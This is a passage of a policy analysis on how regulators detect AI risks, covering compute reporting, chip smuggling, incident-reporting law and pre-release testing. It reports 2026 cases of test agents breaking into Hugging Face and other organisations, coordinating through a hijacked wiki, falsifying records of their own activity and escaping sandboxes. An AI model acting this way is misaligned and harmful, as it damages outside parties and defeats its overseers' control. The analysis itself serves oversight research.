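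Little is publicly known about the notifications the Commission has received. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but the list can name the models without giving the compute estimates or the calculations behind them. Researchers could still use the list to notice that a model was missing and ask why, though it would not help much with a model the provider had never announced.

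### Following the chips

Regulators can also get information from chip sales. A company can keep a training run secret, but it has to buy the chips from someone, and very few firms design the most advanced ones. The United States requires a licence to export such chips to China and certain other destinations. The exporter tells the Commerce Department what it is sending, to whom and for what purpose, and Commerce can refuse the licence before the chips leave.

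A US Commerce Department policy from May 2025 makes chip exporters part of the detector. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a seller that knows a customer will use chips to train certain AI models may need a licence, or face penalties, even where the ordinary rules would not require a licence. Commerce also gave sellers warning signs to look for, such as a buyer whose data centre lacks the power or cooling to run the chips it is ordering. A careful seller can check for that, but it is harder to find out who will be using the chips a year later.

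At the same time, Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a much wider licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. A later draft rule would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, but the department withdrew it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). An official described the draft as preliminary, and Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says it never got past an early stage. Worldwide licensing would have burdened trade heavily, but it would also have given Commerce something close to a register of the world's large chip buyers, including those in countries that smugglers route purchases through.

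Biden's order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with possible uses in cyber attacks. The providers' foreign resellers would have to verify each foreign customer's identity and record names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses used to log in. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order.

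These cloud reports would have been the closest thing to independent evidence about a training run, because the cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. But they would have covered only foreign customers, and a developer that trains in its own data centre has no cloud company to report it.

### Smuggling, and how much of it there is

Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, acknowledged chip smuggling at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as believing that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

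Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and is now under federal investigation. Two days before the hearing, Huang told House investigators in writing that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. His statement to the Senate said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) describes the change in detail. The investigation has not publicly established that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

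Whether the detector failed in this case depends on what Commerce and Nvidia knew, and when. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the letters in which Commerce may have warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. If Commerce did warn Nvidia and sales continued, officials had detected the problem and the failure came later. If neither suspected anything until journalists began to ask, the detector failed. Senators from both parties pursued the question in the hearing recorded in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), but the public record does not yet settle it.

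Huang's admission establishes that smuggling happens, but not how much. In the best-known estimate, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect, coming from press reports, court cases and sellers' advertisements. If all the chips were equivalent to H100s, the low figure would fill a tenth of the smallest cluster reportable under Biden's order, and the median would fill nearly one and a half such clusters. The difference matters greatly for judging whether smuggled chips could train a leading model. The chips are also probably scattered among many buyers, which makes them less useful for one large run than the total suggests.

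One way to check where chips are is to count them at the customer's premises. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Huang on his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. If the inspector opens the cabinets and checks serial numbers, a count is good evidence of where the chips were that day, but they could be moved the next week.

Location verification would repeat the check remotely. A server at a known place sends a challenge to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key and returns it. Since signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within

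(0.01 s × 200,000 km/s) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A chip that answers a server in Singapore quickly enough cannot be in China. A slow answer is weaker evidence, because network congestion also delays replies from chips that are where they should be. A chip that doesn't answer may be smuggled, broken or switched off. The method also depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require some form of location verification on exported chips. Hanson reports that Congress may attach export-control proposals to the year-end defence bill.

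None of this would catch a Chinese company that rents chips legally installed in Malaysia or Singapore, because the count would be correct and every chip would respond from the right place. Lawmakers have raised this kind of remote access as a separate concern, and only the cloud company's customer records would reveal it.

### What outsiders can measure

Epoch AI has no legal power to demand information. It estimates chip sales from manufacturers' revenue, prices and supply-chain data. For data centres, it combines satellite photographs with building permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is especially helpful because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the size and number of a site's cooling units indicate how much heat its owner expects to remove.

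An H100 with its share of the server and network draws about 1.4 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000, the size at which Biden's order required a report, would need about 140 megawatts for its computers alone. That is as much power as a small city uses, and it is very hard to hide from a satellite or an electricity company. Commerce could have used outside measurements to find out whether the owner of a cluster this size had failed to report it.

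Commerce could not have learned from it what the cluster was doing. Running for a year at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, the cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is enough for twelve training runs of 10²⁶ operations, or for one run twelve times as large. The owner might also have used every chip to answer customers' questions and trained nothing. The roof and the power lines would look the same in each case. Modern developers also spread single runs over several sites, so a building may not correspond to any one model.

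Epoch also estimates the training compute of individual models from published details such as parameter counts or the hardware a developer mentions. Where the details are good, it allows for an error of about a factor of three. If it estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the European threshold. If the provider had not notified the Commission, the estimate would justify a letter but not a penalty. At 5 × 10²⁶, the whole range lies far above the threshold, and a provider that had not notified the Commission would need a good explanation. Outside estimates are most useful for the largest models, provided the public knows that the models exist. For an internal model, Epoch's only evidence may be that a data centre is in full use.

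Combining sources would narrow the gap. Suppose manufacturers reported sales of a million chips to a region and the owners of large clusters there declared 700,000. The missing 300,000 might be in small clusters, in warehouses or in another country, but an inspector would at least know how many chips to look for. American officials could have begun comparing cluster reports with manufacturers' records under the 2023 order, but there is no public evidence that they did.

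### Unverified reports and unused reports

The argument that the detector is the weak point rests on self-declaration. In both the American proposal and the EU rule, the developer decides whether its training run counts, calculates the figure and submits it. Dishonest or careless developers are therefore the most likely to be missing from the records, and officials who rely on those records have no reason to visit them. Fishing crews who reported their own catches posed the same problem, but a fisheries inspector can board a boat and see at once what is in the hold.

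That argument is strong for runs near the threshold and for internal models. It is weaker for the largest runs, which involve hundreds of employees, several suppliers and a data center visible in satellite images. Lying to federal officials is also a crime in the United States, and a company had little to gain from lying under the American scheme, because an honest report would have imposed almost no burden beyond the paperwork.

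The reporting regime gave Commerce little power to act on what it learned. Suppose a developer had truthfully told Commerce in 2024 that it planned a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that it had poor protection against theft and that its previous model had given testers real help with a biological weapon. Commerce could have asked more questions, but neither the order's reporting section nor the proposed rule allowed it to stop the run or demand better safeguards. According to the proposal, the information would help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of such models and whether to invest in the defence industry to counter their dangers. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the order also did not impose consequences on companies that failed to comply.

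In the simple model, e was close to zero, so even a perfect report would have corrected very little. Defenders of reporting can answer that governments need information before they know which powers to ask for, and that a warning of a dangerous model might have moved Congress or the intelligence agencies to act. This is a fair defence of a temporary scheme, but it is less convincing for a permanent one whose reports were confidential, since legislators cannot respond to a danger they have not heard about. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration more recently required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. No compute reporting duty existed at the time, so knowing what the model could do was evidently enough for the administration to act.

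The European duty has less of this defect. Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP brings a model under extra obligations, so a notification has a legal effect even if no official reads it closely. Those obligations also give a European provider more to gain from a low estimate than an American one had, so verification matters more. In chip controls, the detector is more likely to be the weak point. Commerce can refuse a licence and prosecutors can charge a smuggler, but neither can act on a diversion that nobody has noticed.

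For American training runs, it has mattered little in practice since January 2025 whether the weakness lies in the detector or the effector, because the duty to report, which belongs to the director, no longer exists. Hiring inspectors would not help an office that nobody has to report to. If Congress passed something like the SAFE draft, both older weaknesses would matter again, because a limit on the inputs to a model would give compute reports a direct consequence. Developers would then have their first strong reason to understate their compute, and officials would need access to the chip logs to know whether anyone had kept to the limit.

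## Gathering information: incidents

A government can learn from compute reports how large a training run is and where the chips are, but not what the finished model does. Incident reports are supposed to cover that, and events in 2026 were a hard test of whether they do. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) entered other organisations' computer systems without being told to, while developers were testing or training them. Many of these cases eventually became public, so outsiders can compare what happened with what the authorities learned.

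### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well agents running on its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. According to LawAI, there were roughly 1,200 agents, and 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Most of this was done by an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, played a smaller part.

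| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission and leave one another messages | An OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the messages; they advise that the test can continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server | OpenAI's incident responders |
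| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects an unknown attacker |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, though not who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone |

Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its role partly by luck, when some agents attacked its systems on 19 July and set off an alarm, and the investigation that followed found Hugging Face credentials.

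OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Detection had at least partly worked, since staff saw the messages in May and again in June, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not grasp their significance in early July.

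### The other incidents

In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download code, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' credentials, according to LawAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports OpenAI's response that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. Independent researchers made the incident public on 11 September.

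Researchers outside OpenAI also found that its agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* dates the occupation to the spring and adds, citing Reuters, that OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. Another incident, the June breach of an Australian government health portal, came to light at about the same time.

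Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. By September it had disclosed four break-ins, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explained that a misconfiguration had connected tests that were meant to be simulated to the real internet. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two odder cases that emerged in October. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department in May and August. Another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

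CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes the admissions by Anthropic and Meta as a response to OpenAI's. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The developers seem to have found these incidents because they had started looking for them.

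### The European duty to report

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information about them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Everything then depends on the word "serious". Legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

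- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face breach fits none of them comfortably, so on the wording alone OpenAI had nothing to report. The breach injured nobody, and LawAI considers that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law and that nothing public points to a sufficiently grave violation of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, but "property" in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

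The Commission's guidelines close part of the gap. Paragraph 103 extends the term to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" and gives cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as examples. LawAI argues that this can cover attacks by the model as well as attacks on it, because a model that copies itself out of a secure environment is the one doing the attacking. Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice is clearer. It requires signatories, including OpenAI, to report if their model's involvement directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither text sets a minimum amount of damage or binds a court.

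It is also unclear which model triggers the duty, because it is disputed whether the Act covers internal models at all. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably fell outside the reporting regime, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. LawAI answers that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was also involved. Once a released model brings an incident within the Act, a report that left out the internal model, which was mainly responsible, would hardly contain the "relevant information". This argument works for the Hugging Face incident, but only just, because OpenAI released Sol two days before the break-in began. It would not have worked if the internal model had acted alone.

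A duty to report therefore depended on reading the rule broadly in several ways. A cyberattack had to count even if it caused none of the four harms, the rule had to cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, the breach had to be serious enough, and Sol's smaller part had to be enough to bring the internal model under the rule. LawAI's interpretation fits the rule's purpose better, because a regulator cannot supervise the risk if it never learns of such a breach. A company would still have had a reasonable legal argument for not reporting.

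### What reached the AI Office

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. Yet 高 (2026) reports, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, however, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public.

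The two accounts are compatible. The Act sends incident reports to the AI Office, not to Parliament, so Benifei could easily have learned from the blog what officials already knew. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and published its account the next day, so the Commission had perhaps a day's notice. That notice came well within the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, which would have run until 25 July. Benifei also wanted the Office to be more active. That criticism holds, because the Office learned who was responsible only when OpenAI told it.

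| Incident | Did the AI Office receive a report? |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Yes |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | No formal report by 18 September |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Accounts conflict |
| Australian health portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI has not said |
| Three outside organisations (Anthropic) | Anthropic informed the Commission; not clear whether by formal report |
| Visa forms and police tip (Anthropic) | Not publicly known |
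| Meta's and Google's cases | Not publicly known |

The Next Web cites a Reuters report in which a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. The Reuters version is more likely because it is more specific, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived, and it may have come only after journalists had the story. The incident also fits poorly into the Code's reporting categories, which give companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a website full of agents' messages doesn't clearly belong in either category.

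The RubyGems incident is the clearest example of a gap in reporting. By mid-September OpenAI knew about the incident and was discussing it with the AI Office, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty to report fairly narrowly. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission has since judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their summer incidents were insufficient, and has sent both companies formal requests.

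### California's four categories

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Three of the four categories cover only incidents that have already physically harmed someone or, in one category, caused at least $1 billion in damage.

| Category | Threshold | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No stolen weights, no injury |
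| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The deception category comes closest. Some agents falsified the records of their own activity, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Because the law gives no measure of a material increase in that risk, a developer could reasonably have concluded either that the breach demonstrated one or that it did not. State officials considered the breach to be below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped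 Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

The legislature chose this gap. Amendments to SB 53 in 2025 narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Wiener also wrote SB 1047, so his opinion is not neutral. But since the breach, OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have also called for SB 53 to be stronger.

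Even a reportable incident would have given the state little information. The developer has to say when it happened, why it counts as a critical safety incident and whether the model was in internal use, and to add a "short and plain" description, which could be a single paragraph. SB 53 gives Cal OES no authority to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Large developers also send summaries of internal-use risk, which provide some of the missing information. These normally arrive every three months, though Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* notes that a developer may specify another reasonable schedule. Developers need only summarise the assessments they choose to make, so a developer that investigates less thoroughly has less to report.

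Another weakness is that the law lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports to other parts of the state and federal governments, but not to other developers. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a commercial product that other companies also use. OpenAI told the manufacturer, but if it had told only Cal OES, the agency could not have warned a rival running the same software. The public receives only aggregated information, once a year.

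After the breach, California's Executive Order N-9-26 directed the Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments in consultation with Cal OES, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers losses of control like this one. The order does not change the duty itself, because only the legislature can do that. LawAI's proposed amendments would require developers to report four kinds of event even if nobody was harmed: a model getting round its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, damage to critical infrastructure, and unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model. The amendments would also let Cal OES add categories by regulation and warn exposed developers confidentially. Large developers would replace their summaries with quarterly risk reports, which they would update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially.

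### Definition, discovery or fear

An incident may go unreported because the law did not require a report (a director weakness), because the company did not know about the incident, or because the company knew but feared the consequences of reporting it.

California did not require a report on the Hugging Face incident because its definition of a reportable incident did not cover it, even though OpenAI knew what had happened and had disclosed it publicly. For RubyGems, weak discovery may explain the silence over the summer, since it is not clear when OpenAI first learned of the incident. Weak discovery cannot explain the missing report in September, which is most likely due to uncertainty about the definition.

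In the other cases, most of the delay came before the company discovered the incident. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip, and the police heard about it at most a couple of weeks later. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise that the agents were its own, and one more day to announce it. A stricter reporting deadline would have saved very little time in either case. The incidents that other developers found only after July show that a company can have nothing to report because nobody has checked.

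The two laws differ on whether developers must look for incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Code commits signatories to set up and resource processes for tracking relevant information throughout a model's life. A signatory that doesn't look is breaking that commitment, so the weakness lies in the detector. SB 53's reporting rules contain no such duty, which is why LawAI wants to add one requiring reasonable detection procedures. Until California does, a developer can avoid learning about incidents without breaking the law, so part of the fault lies with the director.

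The evidence that companies stayed silent out of fear is weaker. The AI Office could not fine anybody until 2 August 2026, so its penalties can hardly explain silence in May or June. Lawsuits, criminal complaints and bad publicity were already possible, and fear of embarrassment could explain why OpenAI's confirmation came weeks after its leaders learned of the wiki. A slow investigation or a sincere belief that the matter was trivial could explain the delay equally well. Several companies also disclosed damaging incidents when no law clearly required it. Fear may well matter more from now on, as fines become possible and courts begin to use the reports.

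### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) already counted events that could have caused harm as incidents. GovAI now recommends that reporting duties cover near misses, and the events of summer 2026 support this. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied to near misses, the alert of 27 June would have led to a report by 2 July, and the discovery of 5 July to another by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face. A regulator might not have acted in time, but OpenAI would have had to explain to someone outside the company why it had let one test continue and then restarted the others. Writing that explanation might itself have brought the matter to the attention of the right people.

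One objection to monitoring is the volume of false alarms. Suppose a developer runs ten million agent tasks a month and agents try to get round a control in one of every 100,000. A monitor that catches all 100 attempts but also flags 0.1 per cent of harmless tasks will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. Küsters raises this difficulty about monitoring models' written reasoning, and notes that OpenAI's first usable clues came from its infrastructure instead.

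A near-miss rule therefore needs a threshold, which brings back the problem of judgement. In October three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected, and a "control near-miss" as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Hoefer considers the shared vocabulary real progress. But two honest engineers could disagree about whether a risk was reasonably foreseeable, much as they could about a "materially increased" risk in California.

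LawAI's list of observable events avoids most of this. Whether an agent got past the controls is a matter of fact, so the unauthorised internet access in May would have counted without any estimate of risk. LawAI would add a catch-all for near misses and other events that the developer considers material to public safety. The catch-all is weaker because a company can always decide that an event was not material, but this would matter little if the list were good.

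### Internal models

Nearly all of the incidents happened during training or testing. Developers run their most demanding tests before release, often with safeguards off, so a duty that begins only when a model goes on the market misses the period when its behaviour is least understood. Küsters draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

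Europe faces a legal difficulty, because new guidelines could explain how the Commission reads Article 2(8) but could not repeal it. LawAI's suggestion of extending reports to internal models whose actions have a foreseeable and substantial effect within the EU might therefore need an amendment. Developers may also object that reports would expose unreleased research. Keeping the reports confidential would answer much of that objection, which is also weak once an agent has acted outside the developer's systems, because the research has then affected people who never agreed to take part in it. An amendment limited to such outside effects would be easier to defend than one covering every failed experiment, but it would leave out warnings like those of June and early July unless a near-miss rule covered them.

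### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company that reports an incident from some of the consequences. Hoefer explains that one might be necessary because a candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is the information a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. In the earlier example, a company stayed silent because reporting would cost €80 million and silence would cost an expected €60 million. If protection cut the cost of reporting by €30 million, to €50 million, reporting would cost the company less than silence.

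The Code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI proposes that the AI Office also treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, while IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* favours protection from legal liability arising from the reports. Under this wider protection, a company could release an unsafe agent and escape liability by promptly reporting the harm, leaving the victim to pay. The American aviation reporting scheme limits this risk by excluding accidents and crimes. With a similar exclusion, an AI scheme would protect reports of near misses but not reports of a breach like the Hugging Face incident.

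Since fear is the least well documented of the three causes, GovAI's suggestion of a pilot seems about right. A safe harbour cannot help a company report incidents it has not noticed. The opposite approach is to make silence riskier. In October, agents that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing probed Epoch AI's live website for answers that did not exist and impersonated Epoch AI's staff. Both organisations published full accounts, though no regulator required it. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this to each side's certainty that the other would publish.

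### Powers to investigate

The most detailed public evidence about Hugging Face comes from reports that OpenAI wrote or arranged. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period excluded the warnings of May and June and the response after the breach. To its credit, OpenAI covered both in its own report, but only OpenAI assessed its delays.

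LawAI would let Cal OES compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. This requirement is modest but useful, because outsiders revealed the RubyGems incident four months after it happened, and the researchers and OpenAI still disagree about what the agents tried to do. The practical objections are that California's Department of Justice already has general powers of investigation, that expert staff are scarce, and that a file describing how agents broke out of a laboratory would be a target for theft. These are reasons to reserve full investigations for the most serious cases, as GovAI recommends, but not to let the company concerned set the scope of every inquiry.

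In several of these cases, the investigation started with a victim or an independent researcher. Since August the AI Office has had channels for public complaints and for whistleblowers, which give it sources other than the provider. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it, which might have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker several days sooner. Victims' reports matter even more for models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer would be watching such a worm, so the first report would have to come from someone whose computer it had reached.

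## Gathering information: model testing

Incident reports reach an authority only after something has gone wrong. Testing is the part of the detector that should find problems beforehand, by observing a model under controlled conditions. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes capability, what a model could do, from alignment, what it would do. In a capability test, the tester gives the model a dangerous task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and measures how far it gets. In an alignment test, the tester gives it an ordinary job and watches whether it breaks into something anyway.

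### How a test becomes evidence

Testers choose which risks to test for and learn little about the others. A company that tests only for hacking and biological weapons will not find out whether its model manipulates customers. This gap is probably common, since most of the companies in SaferAI's study made no commitment to look for risks beyond those they had listed.

The tester then builds a task that stands in for the danger, since nobody can let a model attack a real hospital. Paskov and colleagues describe two ways the task can mislead. The score may mismeasure performance on the test itself, because rewording the questions or changing their format can alter the results substantially. Or the score may be accurate but a poor guide to the real world. Meta tested its Llama 3 model by checking whether it complied with harmful requests, but the result applied only to the unaltered model, and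 anyone could download the model and cheaply remove its refusals.

The difficulty of a test is also hard to judge. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private firm that tests models' hacking skills, reports success rates on challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 per cent of the easy challenges, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63, 30 and 39 per cent. Chance may partly explain why neither model's success rate fell steadily as the challenges got harder, but the labels may also reflect what people find difficult, which is not always what models find difficult. A safety policy with a threshold at "solves hard challenges" could therefore be stricter or looser than intended.

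Next, the tester has to bring out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. Mistakes at this step usually make the score too low, because a model may need more time, better tools or a different prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual caps on computing power changed the measured ability and apparent speed of progress.

Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI later received a newer version, which did better and became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. The pre-release test had therefore understated the capabilities Anthropic would soon have.

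The tester then compares the score with a threshold. Success is much easier to interpret than failure. If a model can break into a network in one attempt out of ten, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A tester who stopped after ten attempts would miss the ability about a third of the time, whereas a criminal could simply keep trying.

Many thresholds also depend on words whose meaning no test score can settle. Under one of its two criteria for "Critical" cyber capability, OpenAI asks whether a model can devise and carry out novel attacks on "hardened" targets, given only a high-level goal. People can disagree about what counts as novel or hardened. When early results for GPT-6 Astra were strong but inconclusive, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and expanded its testing of safeguards accordingly. This is a sensible response to uncertain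 results because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe.

Finally, a test report that omits the conditions can mislead in either direction. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by a group that assesses biological risks, gives the model a score of about 61 per cent on a virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. That score excludes questions the model refused to answer, and SecureBio obtained it with the biological filters switched off. Members of the public would get far less help from the model. But a developer that reported only results with the filters on would conceal what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

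### Who tests, and on what terms

| Tester | Right of access | Timing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complete, for their own models | From training onwards | System cards, usually at release |
| Private evaluators | By agreement with the developer | Often in the last weeks before release | Often, after release |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | Before and after release | Selected results |
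| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement | Before and after release | Some results |
| EU AI Office | Legal power, backed by fines | When the Act's conditions are met | No duty to publish |

Developers have the best access to their models, but also the strongest motive to interpret test results favourably. They publish their findings in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on the day of release, 17 November, and covers biological, chemical and cyber abilities, AI self-improvement, safeguards and the model's use inside the company. Companies have not always published so promptly. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan) describes a report that appeared weeks after the model. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report by the time of release, but they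 still choose most of the tests.

Private evaluators need an invitation, but they can keep control of their methods. SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions for getting the most out of GPT-6.2 Astra but designed its own assessment. It also received versions unavailable to customers, including one without any biological safeguards.

SecureBio's work shows how a test can lead to a correction before release. It received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and sent preliminary findings on 30 October. With the outer filters off, the model refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help getting dangerous DNA orders past manufacturers' checks. Earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied an updated version on 6 November, which refused every request in that test, again with the filters off. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November,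 and a summary became public on 2 December.

The outer filters had blocked these requests throughout, so customers would probably have been safe without the correction. The model's own refusals matter if somebody gets round the filters, or if OpenAI switches the filters off for a trusted user.

AISI is a British government research organisation founded in 2023. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced systems. It describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, worked with AISI in 2024 to test OpenAI's o1 before its release. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found less capable at hacking than the leading American models.

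Outsiders are unlikely to see detailed results from the voluntary 30-day process under President Trump's order, because the tests are classified.

Only the EU AI Office has a legal right to test models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance when the provider's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. Paskov and colleagues note that after a bad result, the provider could have to add safeguards, take the model off the market or, in extreme cases, pay a fine. But the Act does not require the Office to test any model before release.

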